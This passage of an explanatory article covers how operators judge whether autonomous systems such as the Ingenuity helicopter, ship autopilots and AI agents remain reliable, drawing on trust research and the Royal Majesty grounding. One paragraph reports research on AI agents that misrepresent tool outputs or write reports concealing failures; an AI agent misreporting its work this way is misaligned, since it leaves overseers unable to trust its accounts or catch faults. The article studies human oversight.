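# Trust, handover and retirement of autonomous systems: how operators judge whether a machine is still reliable

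## What supervising an autonomous system involves

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for a period without a person directing each action. Examples include driverless taxis, ship autopilots, satellites and AI agents (programs built on a language model that work through long tasks on a user's behalf). Each normally has an operator, who is responsible for watching the system in service and intervening when needed. Operators have to judge whether the system still works well enough, usually with incomplete information and sometimes in a hurry. Psychologists and engineers have studied that judgement since at least the 1970s.

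In June 2022 the operators of Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter on Mars, had to judge whether it was still reliable after a sensor failed. The helicopter flew itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, too long for anyone to steer it by hand. The failed sensor, an inclinometer, measured the direction of gravity before take-off. *Mars helicopter Ingenuity has a dead sensor* explained that without this measurement the flight software could not work out the helicopter's roll and pitch, which describe how it is tilted in flight. Winter was also coming, and Universe Today's *Ingenuity has Lost its Sense of Direction, but It'll Keep on Flying* noted that the helicopter, meant for a few flights, mostly in the Martian spring, was already having trouble staying warm.

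The team had foreseen this sensor failure. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, wrote that they had prepared a software patch before the helicopter reached Mars. They uploaded the patch, checked it and flew again. Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022) reports that the flight lasted just over a minute and covered 179 metres.

An operator who suspects a machine is failing has five choices. The operator can keep running it as before and accept the risk, or restrict it to shorter trips, lower speeds, better weather or less important work. The operator can also take control and do the task by hand, switch to a replacement such as a standby satellite, or retire the system for good. Repair happens alongside these choices. Ingenuity, for example, stayed on the ground until it was patched, then resumed flying.

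Operators do not always have every option. Ingenuity's team could never take control, and Mars had no second helicopter to switch to. The Space Review's *The future of robotic Mars exploration* recounts that after a rough emergency landing in January 2024, the team restricted the next flight to a simple hop so that the helicopter could determine its position. The landing from that hop damaged the rotor blades. NASA (2024) announced that Ingenuity could no longer fly, and ended the mission.

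### Trust, reliance and reliability

People confuse trust, reliance and reliability in ordinary speech, and researchers have confused them in papers too. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, lists definitions of trust as an expectation, an intention and even a behaviour. The review itself defines trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. For a machine in service, this means the operator's expectation that it will do its task. Reliance is the operator's act of leaving the task to the system instead of checking it or doing it by hand. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the machine does the task correctly under given conditions, whatever anyone thinks of it.

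An operator's behaviour is only a rough guide to their trust, because trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Presumably, overloaded operators also leave tasks to machines they doubt because nobody else is free.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the system's actual reliability. Overtrust is trust above what that reliability warrants, and undertrust is trust below it. Lee and See add two terms that matter when a machine is getting worse. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large fall in performance produces only a small fall in trust. Functional specificity is how far a person's trust is tied to particular functions or modes. A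 driver with high specificity might trust a car's lane-keeping but doubt its handling of roadworks.

*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) criticises the way some researchers still try to maximise trust, whatever the technology. The table shows the problem with that aim.

| | Operator relies on the system | Operator does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **System is reliable** | The task gets done, and the operator can attend to other things. | The benefit goes to waste. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. |
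| **System is unreliable** | Errors go uncaught. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. | The operator does the work by hand or checks every output. This is slow, but it is the right response. |

Both examples come from Lee and See, who use the terms misuse for relying on automation inappropriately and disuse for rejecting what it can do. A grounded ship gets an investigation, but a paper mill that runs a little worse than it could for years probably doesn't, so accident reports are a poor place to look for the harm done by undertrust. The table also simplifies, because reliance comes in degrees and reliability varies with conditions. The same car can belong in the top row on a dry motorway and in the bottom row in snow.

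### How systems degrade

Degradation is a decline in how well a system does its task. It can move a machine from the top row to the bottom without the operator changing their habits.

Gradual wear is the most familiar kind of decline. A battery holds a little less charge each month, or dust slowly clouds a lens, and no day looks much worse than the one before. When a part or sensor fails suddenly, as Ingenuity's inclinometer did, the change has a clear starting point.

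A system can perform worse in a new environment even when every component works as designed. Ingenuity's navigation software used a downward-facing camera to track rocks and other surface features, but by its last flights the helicopter had reached smooth sand with little to track. SpaceNews quotes Grip as saying the root cause of the crash was "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep local slopes. The helicopter had by then completed 71 flights in almost three years, according to NASA, but that record did not show how well it would navigate over terrain with few features.

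Changed software differs from the rest because someone introduces it on purpose, usually to improve the system. A new version can fix one fault and introduce another, and the machine may look the same from the outside until the new fault shows. Grip's plan for patching Ingenuity allowed for this by including a round of checks on the new software between installation and flight. The same concern arises when a supplier replaces the model underlying an AI agent, and the operator may not have chosen the date.

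It matters a great deal whether an autonomous system signals its own problems. Ingenuity's team learned of the failed inclinometer while the helicopter was on the ground, but the problem with the sand became critical in flight.

Automatic control can even hide a fault, as Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on chemical plants and similar processes. If a controller holds the liquid in a tank at a fixed level and the tank springs a leak, the controller opens the inlet valve further and the level gauge doesn't move. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening. The level falls, and the operator learns of the leak, only when the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer make up for the loss. Bainbridge called this "camouflage". She advised that automatic systems should watch for unusual movement in the things they control, and that they "should fail obviously".

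She even rejected graceful degradation, a slow and partial loss of performance, as a goal for computers, because it makes failure harder to spot. Her advice suits a plant that can simply shut down, but she recognised that an aircraft has to keep flying. For aircraft, the useful part of her advice is that any loss of performance should be visible.

AI agents add a further difficulty because their accounts of their own work may be wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list research on agents that call real tools with incorrect settings, misrepresent what a tool returned, or produce reports that conceal failures. An operator who reads only the agent's summary may get no warning of these problems.

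### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automatic part. The leftover tasks tend to be rare and hard, and the machine now does the routine work that used to keep operators in practice.

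Manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. A veteran who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a novice after taking over. If the output then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant or their own corrections are the cause. Something has probably already gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, and the job calls for more skill than usual.

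Knowledge also fades without practice, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Supervising an autonomous system involves monitoring it, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long. Citing vigilance studies, she wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. (Later experiments tested a related worry, complacency, which means checking automation less than its failure rate and the stakes call for.) An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay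 attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more variables into account, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable.

She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Switching to manual is by definition disuse of the automation, but it may also have been the only practice those operators got at manual control.

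Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. As a result, the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training people.

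Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* reports no experiment, so support for its claims has to come from other evidence. Strauch's 2017 review of the same title describes earlier work by Wickens and Kessel, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automatic control. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, also examined accidents since 1983 and judged that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved.

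A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation went with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance when it failed, though the statistical evidence was considerably firmer for the gain than for the loss. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned in 2019 whether it applies in complex real-world settings. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the two did not properly test it. The direction of Bainbridge's argument therefore has decent support, but the size of the effect in a working control room is much less certain.

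### Losing track of the situation

Even an operator whose skills are fresh needs to know what is going on when taking over. Researchers call this situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts about the system and its surroundings, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what comes next. Building it takes time. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller has no such period, and experiments have measured the resulting delay in drivers resuming control.

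Slides by SA Technologies, the consultancy of the engineer Mica Endsley, give several reasons why operators lose awareness. They become less vigilant, and watching is more passive than doing. Automation also changes the feedback they receive, as when a pilot no longer feels through the controls that an aircraft is pulling to one side. The slides cite the Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. Its crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, and not realised which instruction the automation was following.

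Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over when needed, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. People end up safer only if the drop in failures outweighs the operators' loss of readiness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine fails 100 times a year and its operator prevents an accident in 90 of those cases, leaving 10 accidents. If engineers cut the failures to 10 and the operator, now out of practice, prevents an accident in only half of them, 5 accidents remain. If they cut the failures only to 40, the same loss of readiness leaves 20 accidents, twice as many as at the start.

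Keeping operators busy is not enough to keep them attentive. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, notes that users may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on software developers who grow "cognitively distant" from the code they must review and then struggle to fix even simple problems in it. Their position paper takes some of its evidence about agents from users' own reports, so it is better evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is.

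### Levels of driving automation

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts car automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the US regulator NHTSA describes the driver as fully responsible. At Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping Level 3 and that Mercedes-Benz is expected to drop it from facelifted models this year. At Level 4 the system is fully responsible within limited service areas, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. People then have supporting roles such as remote assistance, for which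 the industry consortium AVSC (2026) has published training guidance. The levels define a person's intended role regardless of what that person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, is still the driver.

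## How operators' trust follows a system's record

Operators learn how reliable a machine is mostly by watching it work. Experiments since the early 1990s suggest that their trust follows the machine's record but lags behind it, so when a machine gets worse, trust starts to fall later than it would if operators adjusted it accurately after every success and failure. The experiments also suggest that two people who watch the same record can end up trusting the machine very differently.

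### The pasteurisation plant experiments

Much of this research goes back to papers that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994 on a simulated plant for pasteurising liquid. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with such a plant. Participants operated the plant and could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. The experimenters introduced faults, some temporary and others continuing. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

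A fault reduced operators' trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the effect as exponential, largest straight away and smaller afterwards. After a temporary fault, trust declined and then gradually rose again. When a fault persisted, trust kept declining until the operators understood it and learned to work around it. Because of this slow adjustment, which researchers call inertia, an operator's trust in a degrading machine partly reflects how the machine worked some time ago.

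Trust also failed to recover fully when a controller's reliability improved. Lee and See suggest that this may be because an operator who has switched a pump to manual can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have run it. Distrust then keeps the operator from seeing evidence that might have corrected it. This could also explain some of the differences between people, because a small difference in initial trust can determine whether an operator leaves the controller on and sees it work, or switches it off and learns nothing more about it.

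Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators generally used the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when their self-confidence was higher. Trust minus self-confidence is therefore more useful than trust alone for predicting who will take over. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 6 out of 10, but one rates their self-confidence at 4 and the other at 8. The first will probably leave the controller on, and the second will probably take over.

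Lee built a statistical model from trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias towards automatic or manual control. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the three controllers, and another experiment with different faults gave similar results. This is a close fit for a model of human behaviour, but some of it comes from the personal biases, which matched people's general attitudes to automation and so presumably depended little on how the plant was running.

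Operators can also misjudge their own ability. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did. The problem is worse for real operators because, as Bainbridge argues, manual skills fade. An operator who has not noticed this may take over from a machine that still performs better.

In the studies that Lee and See review, trust depended on the kind of fault as well as its size. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Some studies found a level of reliability below which trust drops steeply, but their estimates range from 60% to 90%, so the threshold probably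 depends on the task.

### What trust rests on

Operators know more about a machine than its record of successes and failures. Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds: performance (what the machine does and has done, including its reliability), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers intended it for).

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity's flight record was performance evidence. Knowledge of how its navigation software worked was process evidence, and it gave operators a reason to expect trouble over smooth sand even though the flight record gave none. Flying through the winter was already outside the purpose NASA had designed the helicopter for.

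When people lack one kind of information about a machine, they guess at it from another kind. They may infer from a long run of successes that the machine's method is sound, or assume that it will do a job well because somebody designed it for that job. According to Lee and See, trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of information, but can collapse quickly when it rests on only one.

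A new machine has no record, so trust in it has to start from something else. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, also with a simulated plant, trust seemed to begin as faith in the machine and only later to depend on how predictable it was. Later attempts to reproduce that order failed. What other people say about a machine can matter too. Lee and See mention a study of warning systems in which false alarms slowed people's responses, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect.

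### When in a run the failures come

How much operators trust a machine can depend on when it fails as well as how often. Lee and See report that people trusted and used automation less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improved. To study timing more closely, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people drive a real robot through a slalom course. Participants could let the robot steer itself or share control with it, and a second task kept them busy enough to need its help. The robot's reliability dropped near the start, in the middle or near the end, depending on the run.

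In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues counted 181 switches between the two modes in runs where reliability dropped in the middle, compared with 125 where it dropped early and 94 where it dropped late. People took about twice as long to switch away from autonomy in the middle-drop runs as in the early-drop runs, apparently because they had already seen the robot work well.

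The results are less clear for switches that followed a warning, which was an audio message after each wrong turn giving the robot's total wrong turns so far and the penalty for them. Only 39 of the 400 switches followed a warning, and among these the longest delays came with early drops. Kaniarasu and colleagues took this to mean that people were slower to recognise a drop near the start, perhaps because they did not yet know how the robot normally performed, though that explanation is a guess. Because so few switches followed a warning, the experiment is stronger evidence that the timing of a drop matters than that any particular timing is worst.

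Among people who switched modes after a warning, those who had already received more warnings said they trusted the robot less but spent more of the run in full autonomy. Both correlations were moderate, at about 0.4. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people cannot separate its mistakes from their own and settle for whichever mode is easier. This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

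Most of these trust ratings came from a questionnaire after each run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that this hides changes during the run and gives extra weight to how it began and ended, so they tracked trust as people drove. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that early drops in reliability still affected trust differently from middle or late ones. Even the late drops in these experiments came within a short session, whereas an operator who has watched a satellite work for six years has a much longer record to set against a failure.

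### The Beta model of trust

A simple mathematical model helps to show what a long record might do. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running count of successes and failures. Their model uses a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The average of the curve is the predicted level of trust:

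trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. For most people in the data, a failure added more to b than a success added to a. The starting values of a and b represent the person's attitude before they see the machine work.

A hypothetical operator starts with a = b = 2, so trust is 0.5. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b. After 20 successes, a is 22 and trust is 22/24, or 0.92. Three failures then raise b from 2 to 11, and trust falls to 22/33, or 0.67. If the three failures come after 200 successes instead, trust falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. It would take 33 failures in a row to bring it down to 0.67.

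Whether the operator with the longer record is making a mistake depends on whether the machine has changed. If its reliability is constant, all 200 successes are evidence of how reliable it is now, and three failures may be bad luck. If a part has worn out or somebody has changed the software, most of those successes are evidence only of how reliable it was before. Guo and Yang assume constant ability and list this among the limitations of their model.

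Discounting old experience removes much of the problem. Suppose the same operator shrinks both a and b by a tenth before adding each new result. Older results then count for less, and very old ones hardly count. The value of a can never rise above 10, however long the record. The table compares the two ways of counting.

| Record before the failures | All experience counts equally: trust before and after three failures | Old experience fades: trust before and after three failures |
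|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 0.92, then 0.67 | 0.97, then 0.44 |
| 200 successes | 0.99, then 0.95 | almost 1, then 0.47 |

An operator who discounts older results reacts to three failures in much the same way after 200 successes as after 20, but also overreacts to chance failures. A single failure after 200 successes cuts this operator's trust to 0.75, compared with 0.98 without discounting. The right discount rate depends on how fast the machine is likely to change. Estimating how much reliability a record demonstrates is a separate statistical problem.

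In the model, if a machine's reliability stays at r, trust settles at rs / (rs + (1 − r)f), where s is the amount a success adds and f the amount a failure adds. For the operator who counts all experience equally, trust in a machine that works 90% of the time settles at 0.75, which is too low as an estimate of its reliability. The same person can therefore undertrust a machine with a steady record and still respond far too slowly when it deteriorates.

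In this model, a failure can also lower trust more than a success raises it even when the two carry equal weight. Suppose each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b. At a = 22 and b = 2, another success would raise trust by about 0.003, while a failure would lower it by about 0.037, because trust near the top of its scale has more room to fall than to rise. The common finding that failures affect trust more than successes do therefore does not by itself prove that people give failures extra weight.

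### Testing the model against data

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' pictures, with help from an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang set the model's starting assumptions using data from the other 38. They then fitted it to that person's first ten ratings and updated it with one more rating every ten trials.

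The Beta model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the other two models because Guo and Yang altered all three to use the same information. Optimo, for example, normally also uses how often the person intervenes. The Beta model also needed regular reports from the person, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials.

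The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang call the people who followed it "Bayesian decision makers". Others were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four participants almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did. More importantly for degradation, the test did not involve a machine that became less reliable after a long good record, so it cannot support the prediction that 200 successes would reduce the trust lost after three failures.

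*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about discounting from 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots searching for survivors. The researchers modelled trust as a response to how the robots' recent success rate compared with their longer-term average. They tried memory windows from 5 to 120 seconds for the recent rate. A window of 30 seconds worked best for the participants as a whole, but 90 or 120 seconds worked best once the researchers sorted people into groups. Their measure of performance was built on the assumption that people give recent events special weight, which may well be true. Trust in their equations also showed inertia, carrying over almost entirely from one moment to the next.

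About 59% of the participants were what Williams and colleagues call ambivalent, meaning their trust rose and fell at roughly similar speeds. Another 33% were pessimistic, losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly. The remaining 8%, only about four people, were optimistic, gaining trust quickly and losing it slowly. In the equations fitted to the pessimists, trust also falls slightly as performance improves, which is hard to believe. Still, two studies with different tasks and models both found that a single formula for everyone works poorly.

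*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*, a 2024 virtual reality study, found that people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what would be expected from the probabilities. This casts doubt on the assumption behind all these models that people notice what the machine is doing.

### Measuring trust during operation

Asking operators about their trust interrupts their work, and an operator in trouble has no time for a questionnaire. To limit this, Williams and colleagues let participants report a rise or fall in trust whenever they liked, and paused the simulation only if 45 seconds had passed without a report. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) also let participants choose when to rate their trust, and used the timing of the ratings to work out what had influenced them.

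Other researchers infer trust from what people do. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, studied 20 people in a driving simulator with Level 3 automation, which participants could freely switch on and off. At some stop signs and red lights, participants rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident. From these ratings and the drivers' use of the automation, the researchers estimated a range for each mental state instead of a single value. They then predicted whether a driver would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later, and their predictions were better than those of the two methods they compared it with.

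The three ratings separate reasons for taking over that look identical from outside. A driver who takes the wheel at roadworks may distrust the car, or may trust it as much as before but think the place is dangerous. Jeevanandam and Jain identified which of the three states influenced each driver's reliance and estimated only those. They suggest that a car could give more warning before handing back control to a driver whose trust exceeds the car's reliability. Their experiment could not test this because the automation drove the whole route without an error, so the results could show drivers trusting it too little but not too much.

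Many studies of AI advice measure trust more crudely, by how often people follow the advice. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers use this same count to judge both whether trust is calibrated and whether reliance is appropriate, which are different questions. If trust is just another name for following advice, it cannot explain why people follow it. They may agree with a recommendation because they had already reached the same answer, or accept it because checking would take too long. The robot drivers who trusted least and used autonomy most show how much trust and reliance can differ.

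Counting only the times people accept wrong advice is an improvement, since it at least separates harmful reliance from harmless agreement. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes that approach, and in its own study users estimate the system's accuracy. Comparing their estimates with the real figure shows whether they overestimate the system. However, an accuracy estimate doesn't account for the stakes. Someone might think a system is 99% accurate and still refuse to rely on it for a landing.

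Benk and Sokol also doubt that calibration makes sense for every task. In their example, a hiker at a fork asks an AI tool for advice and correctly learns that the left path is shorter. But the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt in a storm. The advice was right about distance, but nobody had asked whether distance was what mattered. Calibration requires a way to tell when the machine was right, and the researchers accept that it works for well-defined problems. Controlling a pump or keeping a car in its lane mostly qualifies. Preparing a business plan may not, because people can disagree for months about whether the AI agent succeeded. The Beta model would also have trouble there, because it requires a clear success or failure immediately after each task.

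### Explanations and trust repair

Measuring trust is useful to an operator mainly if something can correct it. Most research on correcting trust began with the problem of too little trust. Trust repair means restoring trust after a machine has failed, usually with an explanation or a correction. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for instance, models people who choose on each trip between sending a robot and delivering the item themselves. After a failed delivery, the robot can respond in one of four ways, and the model treats trust as a hidden state that affects whether the person sends it again. Repair makes sense if the robot is still good enough, but if it has degraded, a well-chosen apology could restore trust that its performance no longer justifies.

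Explanations may help people understand how a system works, which should improve calibration, but the 2026 study of user feedback also cites research in which explanations simply raised trust. They can therefore make things worse when an operator already trusts a machine too much.

*CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions. Its software estimated the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness as numbers between 0 and 1, and intervened when the gap between them grew too large. It responded to overtrust with explanations, but in the logs of 15 sessions, corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where the researchers observed them used against overtrust.

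Six cases without a controlled comparison cannot show whether corrections work better. The measure is also hard to interpret, because a correction might close the gap between trust and trustworthiness by making users more cautious, or by raising the system's score while users trust it as much as before. The trustworthiness score came partly from an observer's judgements, and the estimate of trust came mostly from whether users accepted the system's output, which is the measure that Benk and Sokol criticise. Ding and colleagues present the work as a test of their design, not of what causes trust to change.

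The robot experiments suggest that information can improve what operators do without changing how much they say they trust the machine. According to Yanco, when the robot gave feedback about its own confidence, participants divided control between themselves and the robot more sensibly, but their trust stayed the same. They also had more work to do and switched modes more often, so Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, states, however, that feedback can improve trust. It also states that operators in the project trusted the robot more when they knew less about its situation.

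## Why trust can outlast competence

The experiments on trust dynamics assume that operators see the machine fail. An operator who has stopped looking for failures has no reason to adjust their trust, and one who notices something odd may explain it away. Both happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed route, using the ship's position from a GPS receiver and correcting for wind and current. The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. The rest of this account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

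About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable came loose enough from its connection to interrupt the signal. The cable ran unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and somebody had painted over it at least twice, but the investigators could not establish what pulled it out. The signal came back briefly and then failed for good. Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known position and the distance and direction travelled since. The estimate did not include sideways drift, and a wind of about 16 knots was blowing from the east-north-east. The NTSB calculated that the current raised by such a wind could carry the ship about 8 miles off course in 24 hours, not counting the wind's push on the tall superstructure.

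The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, but it was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch probably could not hear it. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters and marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. Raytheon, the receiver's maker, assumed that other equipment would read this mark. STN Atlas, the autopilot's maker, assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields or stop transmitting, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

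As a further safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This alarm had usually gone off during earlier, brief losses of GPS. This time the receiver and the autopilot were both dead reckoning from the same speed and compass readings, so their positions matched and the alarm did not sound as the ship drifted.

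The officers had apparently come to treat the alarm's silence as proof that the GPS was working. The NTSB calls this primary/backup inversion, the researchers Wiener and Curry's term for when people start to rely on a backup warning and stop looking at the main indicator. Its investigators had seen the same thing in a 1987 airliner crash near Detroit, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the wing flaps.

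The officers had plenty of other evidence, which the table gives roughly in the order it reached them.

| Cue | What it could have told them | Why it did not change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS display, from the first afternoon | The position was only an estimate. | Officers copied coordinates from this display every hour without taking in the letters, which were small and familiar from earlier brief losses of signal. |
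| Loran-C, a separate system using radio stations on land | The ship's true position, at least near the US coast. | Officers plotted only GPS positions. The second officer saw Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed, so he had to know of the failure before he would look. |
| The buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, due at about 19:00 on 10 June | The ship was not in the lanes, because this buoy was not there. | The chief officer saw a radar target at the expected time, bearing and distance. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles away, and glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. |
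| A yellow light and high red lights to port, from about 20:30 | Land was near. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lanes cannot normally see. | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing. |
| A radio call from a fishing boat at 20:42 | A cruise ship was miles from the usual route. | The call conveyed no urgency and came amid conversation in Portuguese. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond. |
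| The second buoy in the lanes | The ship was not where the map placed it. | The second officer never saw the buoy. Because the GPS put the ship on track, he supposed that the radar had missed it, and he told the captain he had seen it. |
| The depth alarm, for perhaps the last 40 minutes | The water was far too shallow. | The alarm was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3. |
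| Blue and white water dead ahead, shortly after 22:10 | The ship was heading into shoals. | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing. |

The chief officer testified that he compared the Loran-C with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. That is hard to explain, because the ship had been drifting for more than a day by then, and if it drifted at a steady rate the gap should have been well over ten miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

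The captain telephoned or visited the bridge several times that evening, asked about both buoys, and checked the positions on the chart and the map on the radar screen. He also required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display", and their hourly plots were not an independent check on that map because both positions came from the GPS. The chart, the map and the receiver agreed because all three showed the same estimate.

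At about 22:20 the ship veered sharply and leaned over. The second officer took manual control. The captain ran to the bridge, where the radar in use was set to a range of 6 miles, switched on a second radar at 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship ran aground at 22:25, about 17 miles from where the officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, while Lee and See give 24.

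The NTSB suggests that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary. That would explain the chief officer's trust in the system, since he had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship. It explains the second officer's trust less well. He missed more of the cues than anyone, yet he had joined the ship only on 1 May, less than six weeks before the accident. His trust presumably came more from his colleagues' behaviour and a convincing map than from a long record he had watched himself. He had learned the system during three weeks of training on board, mostly in normal conditions, so he had probably seen few malfunctions.

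The autopilot's manual had similarly warned that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest, and it recommended automating the oversight as the next stage of development. Bainbridge's objection would be that someone would then have to monitor the automated monitor.

### Complacency and automation bias

The grounding involved both complacency, which is checking a machine too little, and automation bias, which is giving its output too much weight relative to other evidence. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's wrong advice.

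Copying coordinates from a display every hour without noticing the letters "DR" looks like complacency, while deciding that the radar must have missed a buoy because the GPS shows the ship on track looks like automation bias. In practice the two overlap and can seldom be separated cleanly in an accident report. The difference still affects the remedy, because making people look more often will not help someone who has looked and drawn the wrong conclusion.

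### Constant and varying reliability

An accident also cannot show whether a machine's steady record caused the neglect. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored four gauges for malfunctions, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. When the routine detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

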